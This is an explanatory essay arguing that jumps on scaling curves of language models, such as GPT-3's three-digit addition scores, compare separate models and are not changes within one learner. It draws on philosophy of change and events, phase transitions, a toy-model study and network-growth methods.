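# Why emergence across model scale is not an event in any single learner

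## What scaling curves show and what insight is

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text. An ability is called emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. To find such abilities, researchers give the same test to models of different sizes and plot the scores against size, which produces a scaling curve. On some tests, the curve stays near zero for the small models and then climbs steeply. Some writers have compared this climb to human insight, in which a person stuck on a problem suddenly sees the answer. Both look like a step from failure to success, but the curve compares different models rather than tracking a change in one learner.

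### The addition curve

The usual example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, a family of OpenAI language models. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe eight models that share a basic design but differ greatly in size. They tested each model on 2,000 random sums of whole numbers below 1,000, phrased as questions such as "What is 556 plus 497?" The input began with 50 solved examples, a method called few-shot prompting, and only exact answers counted as correct.

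*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) includes a table that lists how many arithmetic operations went into training each model, alongside the scores.

| Size (parameters) | Training computation (operations) | Three-digit sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.25 × 10^20 | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 6.41 × 10^20 | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 1.37 × 10^21 | 0.30% |
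| 1.3 billion | 2.38 × 10^21 | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.77 × 10^21 | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.20 × 10^22 | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 2.31 × 10^22 | 8.40% |
| 175 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 | 80.4% |

Each of the six smallest models gets fewer than 1% of the 2,000 test sums right. The model with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train, gets 168 right, and the largest gets about 1,600. The larger models seem to be adding rather than reciting memorized answers. When Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the test sums, they found only 17 of them, and the wrong answers often looked like human mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit.

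Where the jump lies depends on how one defines it. Wei and colleagues put the emergence of three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters, where the curve first rises. Brown and colleagues put it between 13 billion and 175 billion, where most of the climb takes place. The largest model is more than thirteen times the size of the one before it, while each of the others is roughly two or three times the size of its predecessor. Because OpenAI trained nothing between 13 billion and 175 billion, the data cannot show how steep the climb would look with models in that range.

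The model size at which the jump appears also depends on the test. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion model gets more than half the sums right, while on five-digit addition even the largest model gets only about 9% right. For their plot of arithmetic, Wei and colleagues used a different test, taken from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. This test mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 stays close to zero on it until the 13-billion model, and LaMDA, a family of Google models, stays close to zero until 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 operations. The task is called "modified arithmetic", and a dataset in the test suite MERA appears to follow the same design. In MERA's version, an arrow stands between each sum and its result, and it can mean either "equals" or "add one, and that equals", so the model has to work out the rule from examples.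 If the BIG-Bench version works the same way, it tests more than addition. Wei and colleagues list several BIG-Bench tasks called "simple arithmetic" among those on which performance improves smoothly with size.

### How a model comes to have its abilities

GPT-3 is a neural network, a very large mathematical function. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that function, and together they determine the network's output for any input. According to an explainer by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nobody sets these numbers by hand. They start out random. During training, the network receives text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) at each point. An algorithm then calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and shifts all of them slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

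A training run is one such process from start to finish, in which a single set of parameters changes step by step. Each of the eight GPT-3 models had its own run of 300 billion tokens. The largest model processed about 3.2 million tokens per step, so its parameters changed roughly 100,000 times. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during the run. Each checkpoint is a usable model, so one can give it the addition test and compare its score with those of earlier or later checkpoints from the same run.

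Parts of a training run are random, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the texts. Computers generate these random choices from a number called the seed. Two runs with the same network size and texts but different seeds start and end with different parameters, even when their test scores agree.

Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. In the GPT-3 figures, it is about six operations per parameter per token. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so computation rises in proportion to model size. Researchers can therefore put either quantity on the horizontal axis and get a curve of much the same shape, and "model scale" can refer to either.

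Few-shot prompting involves no training. The 50 solved sums that each model received before a question were part of its input and did not change its parameters. Brown and colleagues call this "in-context learning" because a model may pick up the task from the examples, but whatever it gains lasts only while the examples stay in its input. The differences in the table come from the eight training runs.

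Pretraining loss is a language model's average error in predicting the next token of its training text, and lower is better. Loss falls smoothly across the same eight models whose addition scores jump. Brown and colleagues found that it followed a power law in training computation, with only small deviations over the whole range. This means that each time computation grows by a given factor, loss falls by a roughly constant proportion.

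The two plots also differ in what their lines trace. In the plot of loss, Brown and colleagues drew a line for each model, showing its loss as it falls during training. In the plot of addition, each model has one score and the line connects different models, so moving to the right means moving to a larger network, not further into the training of one network.

### The definition of an emergent ability

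GPT-3's arithmetic was the first standard case in the debate over emergence. The survey by Wei and colleagues supplied the definition, calling an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". CSET lists five earlier papers, from 2021 and 2022, that used the term this way, but the survey became the most cited paper on the subject. Current models add three-digit numbers without difficulty, but the GPT-3 curve still matters because it keeps coming up in later arguments.

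This definition is a narrow version of a broader one, in which emergence occurs when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". Wei and colleagues adapted the broader definition from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who had drawn on the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". The narrow version replaces a changing system with a contrast between some models and others, a difference Wei and colleagues do not discuss. It would hold even if no model ever changed after its developers released it.

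CSET notices a different gap in the definition, which as worded requires neither suddenness nor unpredictability. An ability that grew in small, regular steps from one model to the next could therefore satisfy it. Yet both features are central to the paper. Wei and colleagues write that performance on an emergent task stays near random until scale reaches a critical threshold, then rises well above random, and that nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from smaller models. They call the change a "phase transition", a term from the study of physical and other complex systems.

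"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots results that other teams had already published. Its main figure plots performance against training computation for eight tasks and five families of models, and a second version uses the number of parameters instead of computation. Both captions include the sentence "Each point is a separate model," so the curves don't show any single model at two different times.

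The tasks vary, as do the scales at which performance improves. On a set of 57 exams in subjects such as mathematics, history and law, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some models between 70 billion and 280 billion did substantially better. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 failed at every size, and only Google's PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, beat chance. By contrast, training models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit addition began to help at just 40 million parameters. Two members of the team also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, a process they admit is partly subjective. They listed 67 as emergent and a little under 60 as improving smoothly. On many of the rest, no model beat chance.

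These thresholds can vary between models, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, although GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion had not. Better training text or design details may explain the difference, but nobody has run the very expensive experiments that would separate the causes. Wei and colleagues also raised the possibility that the jumps come partly from all-or-nothing scoring, and researchers dispute how much it contributes.

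### What happens in an insight

Psychologists who study insight often use word puzzles, because a participant can attempt many in one sitting. Moroshkina, Savina and colleagues (2022), in *How Difficult Was It?*, gave Russian speakers sets of three words, such as "chocolate", "truth" and "sorry", and asked for a fourth word that forms an expression with each.

A person trying this puzzle might start with "chocolate" and think of "milk" or "sweet", but neither goes with "truth". Starting from "truth" might suggest "honest" or "plain", but neither goes with "chocolate". After a while the person reaches an impasse, where the same few candidates keep coming back. Part of the trouble is that "chocolate" makes the puzzle look like one about food, and the other two words have nothing to do with food. Then the person thinks of "bitter", perhaps first as a taste but immediately also as a feeling,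 and it fits all three words: bitter chocolate, the bitter truth, bitterly sorry. Psychologists call this change in how a person sees the problem restructuring. The answer may arrive with it so quickly that the solver cannot say where it came from.

People often have an "aha" experience when they reach the answer. Moroshkina and colleagues describe it as a mixture of surprise, suddenness, pleasure and certainty that the answer is right, and they explained it to their participants with the story of Archimedes leaping from his bath shouting "Eureka!" In earlier studies, people reported an aha with only about half of their solutions to puzzles of this type. People also sometimes have the feeling about a wrong answer, or when somebody tells them the answer. The feeling is therefore not a reliable sign that a solver has restructured a problem correctly, though it is a large part of what people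 ordinarily mean by insight.

Theories of the aha experience differ. On one view, people solve such problems unconsciously and have either the whole answer or nothing. Another view emphasizes the quality of the solution, whose parts fit together into a satisfying whole. A third view is that the aha comes from an abrupt increase in how easily the mind processes the problem. Moroshkina and colleagues think these accounts can be combined. Their differences matter less here than the fact that they all concern something that happens in one solver while working on one problem.

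The experiment depends on this. The researchers analysed results from 120 participants, who each worked alone through 50 puzzles, with at most a minute for each, and pressed a key on finding an answer. Suppose one participant has no answer after 20 seconds and types "bitter" after 35. The insight belongs to that participant and happens somewhere in those 15 seconds. The participant already knew the word and has learned no new fact about chocolate, but is no longer stuck. Participants who failed to solve a puzzle saw the correct answer and then reported whether it had given them an aha. Those who had solved it were not asked this second question because, as Moroshkina and colleagues explain, the researchers were interested in the change from misunderstanding to understanding, which someone who already understands cannot undergo.

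### Two questions about the jump

Researchers have discussed insight in neural networks in several contexts, not all of which involve scale. Wei and colleagues briefly mention "aha" moments, but they are referring to work on how often a grammatical pattern must occur in the training text before a network of fixed size learns the rule. Other researchers have compared sudden changes of strategy in people and in small networks. Scaling curves differ from these cases because every point on the curve is a different model.

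A footnote in CSET's explainer shows how easy it is to confuse a difference between models with a change in one learner. It compares abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack to the abilities professional basketball players have but lacked at age five. Each player is one person who learned to play over time. GPT-3's addition curve plots different models, including one that gets under 1% of its sums right and a larger one that gets 80%.

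Does anything undergo the jump on the curve, as the person solving the puzzle goes from being stuck to having the answer? If nothing does, what in human thinking could the jump resemble?

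## Why a difference between models is not an event

A person who solves a word puzzle lacks the answer at one moment and has it at a later one. GPT-3's addition curve also climbs from failure to success, but its low and high scores belong to different networks. The case against treating this rise as something that happened to a learner has five steps:

1. To gain an ability or a solution, a subject must lack it at one time and have it at a later time.
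2. The points on a scaling curve are distinct models, and none of them is an earlier stage of another.
3. Therefore, the rise between two points is not a case of any subject gaining an ability or a solution.
4. An insight is a case of a subject gaining a solution.
5. Therefore, the rise is not an insight.

"Event" here means a change of the kind described in step 1.

Step 2 holds for GPT-3 because each model had its own training run. If OpenAI had trained the largest model first and the smallest last, the curve would look the same. By contrast, reversing a person's progress from being stuck to having the answer would describe a different change.

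Putting training computation on the horizontal axis can obscure this, because computation also accumulates during a single run. After about 22 billion of its 300 billion tokens, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, had already used as many operations as the 13-billion-parameter model used in its entire run. But the curve does not include the largest model's score at that stage. If a researcher instead plotted the checkpoints of a single run against computation, Step 2 would be false of that curve, so the argument would not apply to it.

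### How far the conclusion reaches

The argument implies that no model undergoes this jump, but it doesn't rule out other jumps within a model. The largest GPT-3 model began with random parameters and could not add, and by the end of training it got four sums in five right. It therefore gained the ability at some point or over some stretch of its training, which was an event in the sense of step 1.

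The scaling curve shows only the model's final score. If the model's accuracy had jumped from 1% to 80% within 1,000 of its roughly 100,000 training steps, its point on the curve would be the same as if accuracy had risen evenly throughout training. Similarly, every model on a smoothly rising scaling curve could have learned abruptly. Researchers have to test checkpoints from training to find out how a model improved, and some who have done so report sudden gains.

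The argument also gives no reason to think the difference between the models is an illusion. One model's accuracy on the sums is 72 percentage points higher than the other's. All-or-nothing scoring may exaggerate that gap, but that is a question about measurement and does not affect whether anything changed.

### Variation along a series

Step 1 assumes that a change needs a single subject and two times. Philosophers have disputed both requirements, and one well-known exchange concerns a case much like a scaling curve.

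Bertrand Russell held that an object changes if it has some property at one time and lacks it at another, so a poker that is hot on Monday and cold on Tuesday has changed. J. M. E. McTaggart rejected this view in the second volume of *The Nature of Existence* (1927), and Sider's handout for philosophy students, *McTaggart*, sets out the reply. McTaggart argued that it is always true that the poker is hot on that Monday and always true that it is not hot at other times. Since neither fact ever changes, the two together cannot amount to a change.

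McTaggart then compared the poker with the Greenwich meridian, the north–south line of zero longitude. Part of the meridian lies within the United Kingdom and part does not. "But no one would say that this gave us change," he wrote, as quoted in Sider's other handout, also called *McTaggart*. In place of the meridian, that handout uses the United States, which is mountainous at Colorado's longitude but not at Kansas's.

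McTaggart used the comparison to argue that Russell's account left out real change. In his view, being earlier or later than something else is only a position in a series, like being further north. He thought real change would require events to move from the future through the present into the past, and because he found this movement contradictory, he concluded that time is unreal.

The argument about scaling curves depends only on a point from this exchange that Russell could accept, that a difference between two places on a line is not a change. Model size is such a line, and GPT-3 gets few sums right at one place on it and most of them right at another. If anything, there is less reason to call the scaling curve a change than the meridian, because the meridian is at least one line with different parts, while the curve joins eight separate networks.

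On Russell's account, the puzzle solver and a network in training both change, but the series of GPT-3 models does not. If all of McTaggart's reasoning is correct, a training run contains no change either. But then nobody has ever had an insight, and comparing scaling curves with insight would be pointless because there would be no insights to compare them with.

### Weaker notions of change

Perhaps step 1 is too strict, and the jump would count as a change under a looser notion. One of the loosest is "Cambridge change". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Change and Inconsistency*, a thing undergoes a Cambridge change when the descriptions true of it change. The philosopher Peter Geach seems to have named it in 1969 for Russell, McTaggart and other Cambridge philosophers who had used the idea.

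Cambridge change includes ordinary cases, such as a red thing becoming some other colour, but also cases we would not normally call a change in the thing itself. When Socrates died in prison, his wife Xanthippe became a widow, wherever she was. Geach held that only changes in a thing's own properties are real changes. Paul Helm went further in a 1975 article, which the Theopolis Institute's *Cambridge Non-Events* (2008) summarizes, and argued that a mere Cambridge event such as Xanthippe's widowhood is not an event at all. He was replying to Jaegwon Kim, who had treated her widowhood as an event that depends on Socrates's death without being caused by it.

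The GPT-3 models do undergo Cambridge changes. Once a larger model existed, the 13-billion-parameter model was no longer the best at addition in its family, although none of its parameters had changed. But that is a loss of rank, and the jump on the curve is supposed to be a gain in the ability to add. Even a Cambridge change in ability, the loosest kind of change, would require "gets most three-digit sums right" to be false of a model and later true of the same model. This happened to neither finished model, since the 13-billion model never got most of these sums right and the 175-billion model always did.

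Cambridge changes also seem to depend on ordinary changes elsewhere. *Time without anything changing* (Pruss, 2025) uses the premise that there can be no change unless something undergoes real change. That something is Socrates in Xanthippe's case and, in the case of the 13-billion-parameter model's lost rank, the larger network, whose parameters changed throughout its training run.

A more serious challenge to step 1 comes from philosophers who deny that one subject ever has both properties. In *The Problem of Change*, Uzquiano discusses a candle that is seven inches long and later burns down to five. Nothing can be both seven and five inches long, so we need to explain how the same candle can be both. Perdurantists answer that the candle extends through time as well as space and has parts at different times, much as a road has parts at different places. One of these temporal parts is seven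 inches long and another is five. On this view, as Uzquiano notes, change resembles variation across space.

The contrast in step 2 holds even if perdurantism is true. On that view, two checkpoints of one run are different things with different scores, and so are two GPT-3 models. But perdurantists still distinguish two temporal parts of one candle from parts of two different candles, since otherwise they could not say that any candle burns down. They can restate step 1 as requiring that the earlier and later parts belong to one persisting thing.

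In a training run, there is an obvious reason to count the successive networks as stages of one learner. The algorithm computes each new set of parameters by slightly adjusting the previous set, so the network at step 50,000 depends largely on the network at step 49,999. The 175-billion-parameter model does not depend on the 13-billion-parameter one in this way. If OpenAI had deleted the smaller model halfway through its run, the larger one could have turned out the same. Perdurantism therefore changes the wording of step 1 but not the result. Harder cases, such as networks that engineers copy, enlarge or retrain, raise doubts about what counts as one learner.

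### Events that are not changes

Kim's theory creates a different difficulty, because it allows events in which nothing changes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kim takes an event to consist of an object, a property and a time. The event exists if the object has the property at that time. A poker's being hot at noon is therefore an event, even if the poker was just as hot all morning and stays hot all afternoon.

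On this account, every point on a scaling curve corresponds to an event, since each model had its level of accuracy when the researchers tested it. Kim also allows events made up of several objects and a relation between them. The largest GPT-3 model outscores the next largest by 72 points, and this relation held between the two models whenever both existed. A strict follower of Kim could therefore say that the difference between the models is an event.

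That would only be a point about wording. The event would last as long as both models did, and nothing would go from stuck to unstuck during it. Step 1 uses "event" in a more demanding sense, in which insight is an event because it involves such a change. Someone who accepts Kim's theory can still state the conclusion without the word "event", by saying that the jump is not a change.

There are also reasons to doubt Kim's theory. *Event Theory*, an encyclopedia article, explains that Kim defined events this way because he was interested in what scientists explain, and they typically explain why an object has a property at a certain time. The article also reports an objection by Lawrence Lombard and Jonathan Bennett, who find what Kim says about events more plausible as an account of facts. That one model outscores another looks like a good example of a fact. In Lombard's own theory, an event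 is a change in an object from one property to another of the same range, such as from one temperature to another.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on events, Lombard and Bennett have also claimed that events supervene on their participants, meaning that events cannot differ unless the things that take part in them differ. The entry adds that events without objects are uncommon. The only available participants in the jump on the addition curve are the eight models, each of which has its own complete history. Once we have listed everything that happened in the eight training runs, no other event remains that could be the jump.

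### "The road narrows"

English speakers use verbs of change to describe many things that stay still. A road narrows after the bridge, a mountain range rises toward the west, and house prices fall with distance from the station. These statements can be true, and nobody objects that the road itself hasn't changed in years. One could say in the same sense that GPT-3's accuracy jumps at 13 billion parameters.

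It is accurate to say that an ability "jumps" with model scale, as long as "jumps" is used the way "narrows" is used in "the road narrows." Both verbs describe how one quantity differs along another. Width differs along the road, and ability differs across models of different sizes. The mistake is only in inferring from the verb that something changed at some time.

A simple test of whether a difference is an event is to ask when it happened. If the council removed a lane from a road last spring, the road changed, and we can say that it narrowed last spring. If the road merely has a wide stretch and a narrow stretch, we can say where it narrows, but there is no time at which it narrowed. The jump in GPT-3's accuracy is like the second case, because it falls between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, which is a position on the axis of model size rather than a time.

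The verb "emerge" is appealing partly because of how people read scaling curves. Someone reading a curve from left to right moves from models that cannot add to one that can, much as a driver moves from a wide part of a road to a narrow part and sees the edges close in. The reader's attention shifts from one model to the next, while the models themselves stay the same.

### From a changing system to a set of models

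When Wei and colleagues narrowed their definition of emergence to a comparison of smaller and larger models, they removed the reference to a changing system but kept the vocabulary of change.

One example is the survey's account of the word-meaning test that GPT-3 failed at every size. OpenAI's researchers had suspected that the network's design was to blame and suggested a different one. But according to the survey, performance above chance "eventually emerged" when Google scaled PaLM, a model of broadly the same design, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. Google trained two separate networks at those sizes, though the phrase "scaling PaLM" makes it sound as if Google enlarged a single model.

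"Eventually" does refer to real time. In 2020 no model of that design had passed the test, and by 2022 one had. The event in those two years was a change in what researchers in this field had managed to build, not a change in a model that first failed the test and then passed it.

Philosophers commonly distinguish two kinds of emergence. In synchronic emergence, a whole has a property that its parts lack at the same time. In diachronic emergence, a system acquires a new kind of property over time. The physicist McKenzie (2025) uses a synchronic definition in *Emergence*, a survey of the subject across the sciences. He counts a property of a whole as emergent if the individual parts lack it. The shininess of a piece of gold is emergent in this sense, because a single gold atom is not shiny.

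A jump on a scaling curve is neither synchronic nor diachronic emergence. Synchronic emergence relates a whole to its parts, and the 13-billion-parameter model is not a part of the 175-billion-parameter model. The larger model can add and its individual parameters cannot, which would count as synchronic emergence, but the same is true of a pocket calculator and its transistors, and it requires no comparison with smaller models. Diachronic emergence relates a later stage of a system to an earlier one, and the smaller model is not an earlier stage of the larger one.

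McKenzie mentions an alternative definition that fits training more closely. On this definition, a property is emergent if a system has it in some of its states but lacks it when the states of its parts are random. A neural network starts out roughly like this, with random parameters, and cannot add. If training then gives it that ability, the ability is emergent by this definition because the same network lacked it at the start, regardless of what other models can do.

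### Phase diagrams and phase transitions

Wei and colleagues call the jump a "phase transition", and physicists' use of that term suggests an objection to the argument so far. Physicists routinely plot phase transitions without a time axis. They plot density or magnetization against a control parameter, which is a condition such as temperature or pressure that an experimenter can set. The curve jumps at a critical value, and they say that the material undergoes a transition there. If this is acceptable for water, it might also be acceptable for language models, with size as the control parameter.

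The plots are of the same kind, but two different experiments with water can produce them. In the first, a physicist fills ten flasks, holds each at its own constant temperature between −20°C and 25°C, and records the contents after a week. The flasks below 0°C contain ice and those above it contain water. The plot has a sharp step at the freezing point, although nothing in any flask has melted or frozen since the temperatures settled. In the second experiment, the physicist slowly warms one flask of ice, and the ice melts at some point during the afternoon.

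Both experiments give information about the phase diagram, the map of which state is stable at which temperature and pressure, but melting happens only in the second. Physicists can safely use "transition" for both the boundary on the map and the melting, because heating can take the same sample of water across the boundary. The number of parameters in a language model is normally fixed before training starts, so the runs behind a scaling curve are separate models, like the ten flasks.

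Even in physics, a phase diagram does not determine what a given sample will do. Very pure water can stay liquid well below 0°C because nothing in it triggers freezing. The abruptness of a change also depends on the route. When water boils in an open pan, its density drops suddenly as it turns to steam. But as McKenzie explains, a liquid can also reach the same final state by a path of changing pressure and temperature along which no property jumps. So a large difference between two states, even of one sample, does not show whether the change between them was sudden.

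Size can also be a control parameter in physics, which makes the parallel closer. McKenzie repeats an example from earlier writers in which a few atoms of niobium do not superconduct but a bulk piece does. A physicist who tested grains of increasing size could plot something very like a scaling curve, and each point would come from a different grain.

McKenzie writes that the "size of the system" for a large language model can mean the run time, the amount of training data or the number of parameters. A single model takes in more data as it trains, so a curve against data can follow one learner, but a curve against the number of parameters usually has to compare different models.

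The objection from physics is therefore partly right. A cross-scale jump can be called a phase transition if the phrase refers to a boundary on a map of models, but it does not follow that any model has crossed that boundary.

### A small network with both kinds of transition

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a network in which the map and the crossings can be compared directly. The network has only 18 parameters. It compresses six numbers into two and then tries to reconstruct the original six. It's possible to do this fairly well because only one of the six numbers in each example is above zero.

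Twelve of the network's parameters form six arrows in a plane, one for each input, and the other six, called biases, are added to the outputs. In a solution called the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the sixth can have zero length, so the network effectively discards one input. In the 6-gon, the arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon, and the network uses all six inputs. The 6-gon has smaller errors but requires more exact parameter values.

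The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this exactness. For these two solutions, it is half the number of independent directions in which moving the parameters changes the error. The 6-gon has 18 parameters, but rotating it does not change the error, so 17 directions remain and λ is 8.5. In the 5-gon, the unused arrow's two coordinates and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the error, so 14 directions remain and λ is 7.

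Chen and colleagues first asked which solution a Bayesian learner would favour. Such a learner does not train a network step by step. It starts with a probability for every possible setting of the 18 parameters, the prior, and adjusts these probabilities in the light of *n* examples. The result is the posterior. To compare regions of the posterior, the researchers used a quantity called free energy, which for a region around one solution is approximately

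F ≈ nL + λ log n + c

Here L is the solution's average error, or loss, log is the natural logarithm, and c is a term treated as constant and estimated from the prior. The lower a region's free energy, the more probability it has. When *n* is small, a low λ can make up for a high loss. As *n* grows, nL grows faster than λ log n, so accuracy comes to matter more than simplicity.

| Solution | Learning coefficient λ | Loss L | Prior term c |
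|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.62417 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.37767 |

Subtracting the 5-gon's free energy from the 6-gon's gives −0.02055*n* + 1.5 log *n* + 2.7535. This difference is zero at the critical sample size, which is about 601. By this formula, the 5-gon's region is about six times as probable as the 6-gon's at 500 examples, but only about one-sixth as probable at 700.

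To check the prediction, the researchers generated ten sets of examples at each sample size and drew parameter settings at random from each posterior. The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples, close to the predicted value. The researchers trusted the comparison less below about 400 examples, because their method of sorting the solutions became unreliable there and the formula, which is exact only for very large samples, may not hold.

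Chen and colleagues call this kind of switch an "event", but they calculated the posterior separately for each sample size, so their plot resembles the one from the ten flasks. If a Bayesian learner received the examples one at a time and gradually shifted its confidence from the 5-gon to the 6-gon around the 600th example, the switch would be an event in that learner, but the plot would be the same even if no such learner existed.

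The researchers also trained the network in the ordinary way, adjusting one set of parameters step by step on a fixed set of 1,000 examples. They started it near a 4-gon, a poor solution that uses only four inputs, to make changes easier to observe. In some runs the loss stayed level for a long time, dropped suddenly and levelled off again, and with each drop the arrows moved into a new arrangement. One network passed through two versions of the 4-gon and then reached the 5-gon. In these dynamical transitions, the same network moves from near one solution to near another, so they are events by the standard of step 1. Most of the 30 runs in one set had no such transitions.

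The two kinds of transition involve the same solutions, but they do not match one for one. The formula puts the Bayesian switch from a 4-gon to the 5-gon at about 380 examples, but the training runs that made this move did so with the number of examples fixed at 1,000. With 1,000 examples, the formula makes the 6-gon more than a thousand times as probable as the 5-gon, but the researchers never saw a network go from the 5-gon to the 6-gon during training. They suggest that the two solutions may lie too far apart, or have a barrier of high loss between them, or that the move is possible but very unlikely at any given step. The network would then resemble water that stays liquid below its freezing point.

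Chen and colleagues conjecture that whenever a network in training moves from one solution to another, the posterior also switches between the same two solutions at some sample size. They call this the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis" and do not claim the converse. They list eight dynamical transitions in this network. Their calculations suggest a Bayesian counterpart for six of them and are inconclusive for the other two, where the predicted switch comes at such small samples that slight errors in λ or c could remove it. This is modest support from a very small network.

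In their introduction, Chen and colleagues cite the survey by Wei and colleagues as one of several works in which researchers have observed dynamical transitions. But the survey's scaling curves compare finished models, so they belong with the plots of separate posteriors. The hypothesis would not make them evidence about training either, because it concerns a single network of fixed size as the number of examples changes, not networks of different sizes.

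## What counts as one learner

Each of the eight GPT-3 models had its own training run, so it is natural to count them as eight learners. But engineers can enlarge a network partway through training, or store a small model inside a large one. The smaller and larger models then share parameters, and it is less obvious that they are different learners.

### One set of parameters

By default, two neural networks count as stages of one learner if a training run leads from one to the other by repeatedly adjusting the same parameters. Checkpoints of one run meet this criterion because training changes the parameters' values but not their number or their places in the network.

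The criterion does not require a network's values to stay similar during training. The trained values may look nothing like the random numbers they started as, much as an adult looks nothing like an embryo.

One network's influence on another does not make them a single learner. In knowledge distillation, engineers train one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student depends on the teacher but has its own parameters. If the teacher can add and the student cannot, that difference is not a gain in ability by either network.

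Copying makes it harder to say what counts as one learner, because a checkpoint is a file and engineers can train several copies of it in different ways. In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) enlarged a language model from 3 billion to 12 billion parameters twice, once by adding layers and then widening the network, and once by widening it first. The cosine similarity of the two models' parameters was 0.93 when they had just reached full size and 0.82 after another 12,000 steps, where 1 means that the values are in exactly the same proportions.

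When training branches from one model into two, both can equally be considered later stages of the original, but neither is a later stage of the other. We can follow a change along either branch because an unbroken series of networks leads back to the original. A difference between the ends of the two branches is still a difference between two models, however similar their parameters are.

### Shared data, design or seed

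The GPT-3 models learned from the same collection of text and had broadly the same design. This makes them easier to compare, but they are still separate learners, like pupils who use the same textbook.

Researchers often use one seed for all the models on a scaling curve, but this does not mean that the curve follows one network through several sizes. The seed fixes a network's starting parameters, and Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the starting parameters one seed produces at different model sizes have no meaningful relation to each other.

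Suppose a program uses the seed to generate a long list of random numbers and fills in the parameters row by row. If a small network has rows of 64 parameters and a larger one has rows of 128, the 65th number starts the second row of the small network but lands in the middle of the first row of the larger one. From then on, each number sets a different parameter in each network. Even if engineers matched the starting values, the two training runs would adjust them separately.

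### Networks that grow

*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) describes two ways to enlarge a trained network without changing what it computes. The first makes a layer wider by copying some of its units. Suppose a unit outputs *h* and the next layer multiplies this by a weight *w*, so it contributes *wh*. The method adds a second unit with the same incoming weights, which therefore also outputs *h*, and gives each an outgoing weight of *w*/2. Together they still contribute *wh*/2 + *wh*/2 = *wh*. The second method makes the network deeper by inserting a layer that passes its input on unchanged.

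In symbols, the smaller network is a function *f* with parameters θ, and the larger one is a function *g* with parameters θ′, chosen so that

f(x; θ) = g(x; θ′) for every input x

If the small network gets 1% of a set of sums right, the enlarged network gets the same 1% right. Enlarging the network adds no ability, so any gain must come from later training, when its size stays constant.

The large network starts with the small network's parameters, plus copies and additions, so it seems reasonable to count it as a later stage of the same learner, as a tree is still the same tree after it gains branches. The three researchers call the small network the "teacher" and the large one the "student", but the student does not learn by imitating the teacher. (They also tried training a large network to predict the teacher's internal activity, and this gave no significant advantage.) Someone who insists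 that a learner has a fixed set of parameters will count two learners, but then no single learner has changed size. On either view, no learner acquires an ability by being enlarged in this way.

Engineers still use this approach. *Successive Capacity Growth* (2026) adds layers to image-processing networks with some of the new weights set to zero, so that the layers add nothing to the output at first. But an exact match can be a drawback, because identical copies of a unit may receive identical adjustments and never learn to do different things. Net2Net therefore often adds a little noise when it widens a network. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026), which uses Net2Net as its main baseline for widening, accordingly describes it as approximately function-preserving. The noise could change a test score slightly, but it is unlikely to give a network the ability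 to add numbers.

Other methods do change the network's outputs when it grows. Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, treats model size as a variable that changes during training:

N(t) = N_small if t ≤ τ, and N_large if t > τ

In one experiment, a network with 0.15 billion parameters and no layers between its input and output grew to 60 layers and 7 billion parameters 80% of the way through training. Its loss rose sharply, then fell to within 0.2% of the loss of a network trained at full size from the start.

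Despite the spike, the grown network kept something from its earlier training. Bu trained another full-size network from scratch for only as many steps as a grown network gets after its expansion, and the network trained from scratch ended with a clearly higher loss than the grown one.

Only about 2% of the 7-billion-parameter network's parameters came from the small network, so it is harder to settle whether the two are the same learner. There is no obvious percentage at which a new learner begins. Bu also shows that one can describe the run as training a single large network, whose size never changes but whose deeper layers stay at zero until step τ and then "teleport" to their starting values. The loss spikes and recovers at the same steps either way, so we can say when performance changed without first deciding how many learners there were.

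In these runs, enlarging the model does coincide with a change, but for the worse. *Growing Transformers* (Bochkov, 2025) reports the same pattern when adding layers three at a time and training only the newest three and the output layer. Loss spiked briefly after each addition and recovered quickly, though Bochkov ran each comparison only once. The size of the spike may not matter much for later training. In *SPARKLING* (2026), researchers widened a model after 100 billion tokens and trained it for another 100 billion. The method that caused the smaller initial disturbance led to a higher final loss.

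### What growth does to abilities

Wang and colleagues also grew a larger model in stages, which comes close to a scaling curve for one learner. They trained a 17-billion-parameter model on about 600 billion tokens, then doubled its layers to reach 35 billion parameters. After another 300 billion tokens, they widened it to 70 billion parameters and trained it on a final 100 billion tokens. Its average accuracy on a set of exams and other multiple-choice tests was about 58.6% at 17 billion parameters, 62.0% at 35 billion and 64.2% at 70 billion.

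Much of this gain would probably have come without growth. When Wang and colleagues compared the final model with a 17-billion-parameter model trained with the same total computation, the larger model was ahead by only about 3 points, roughly half of the total improvement.

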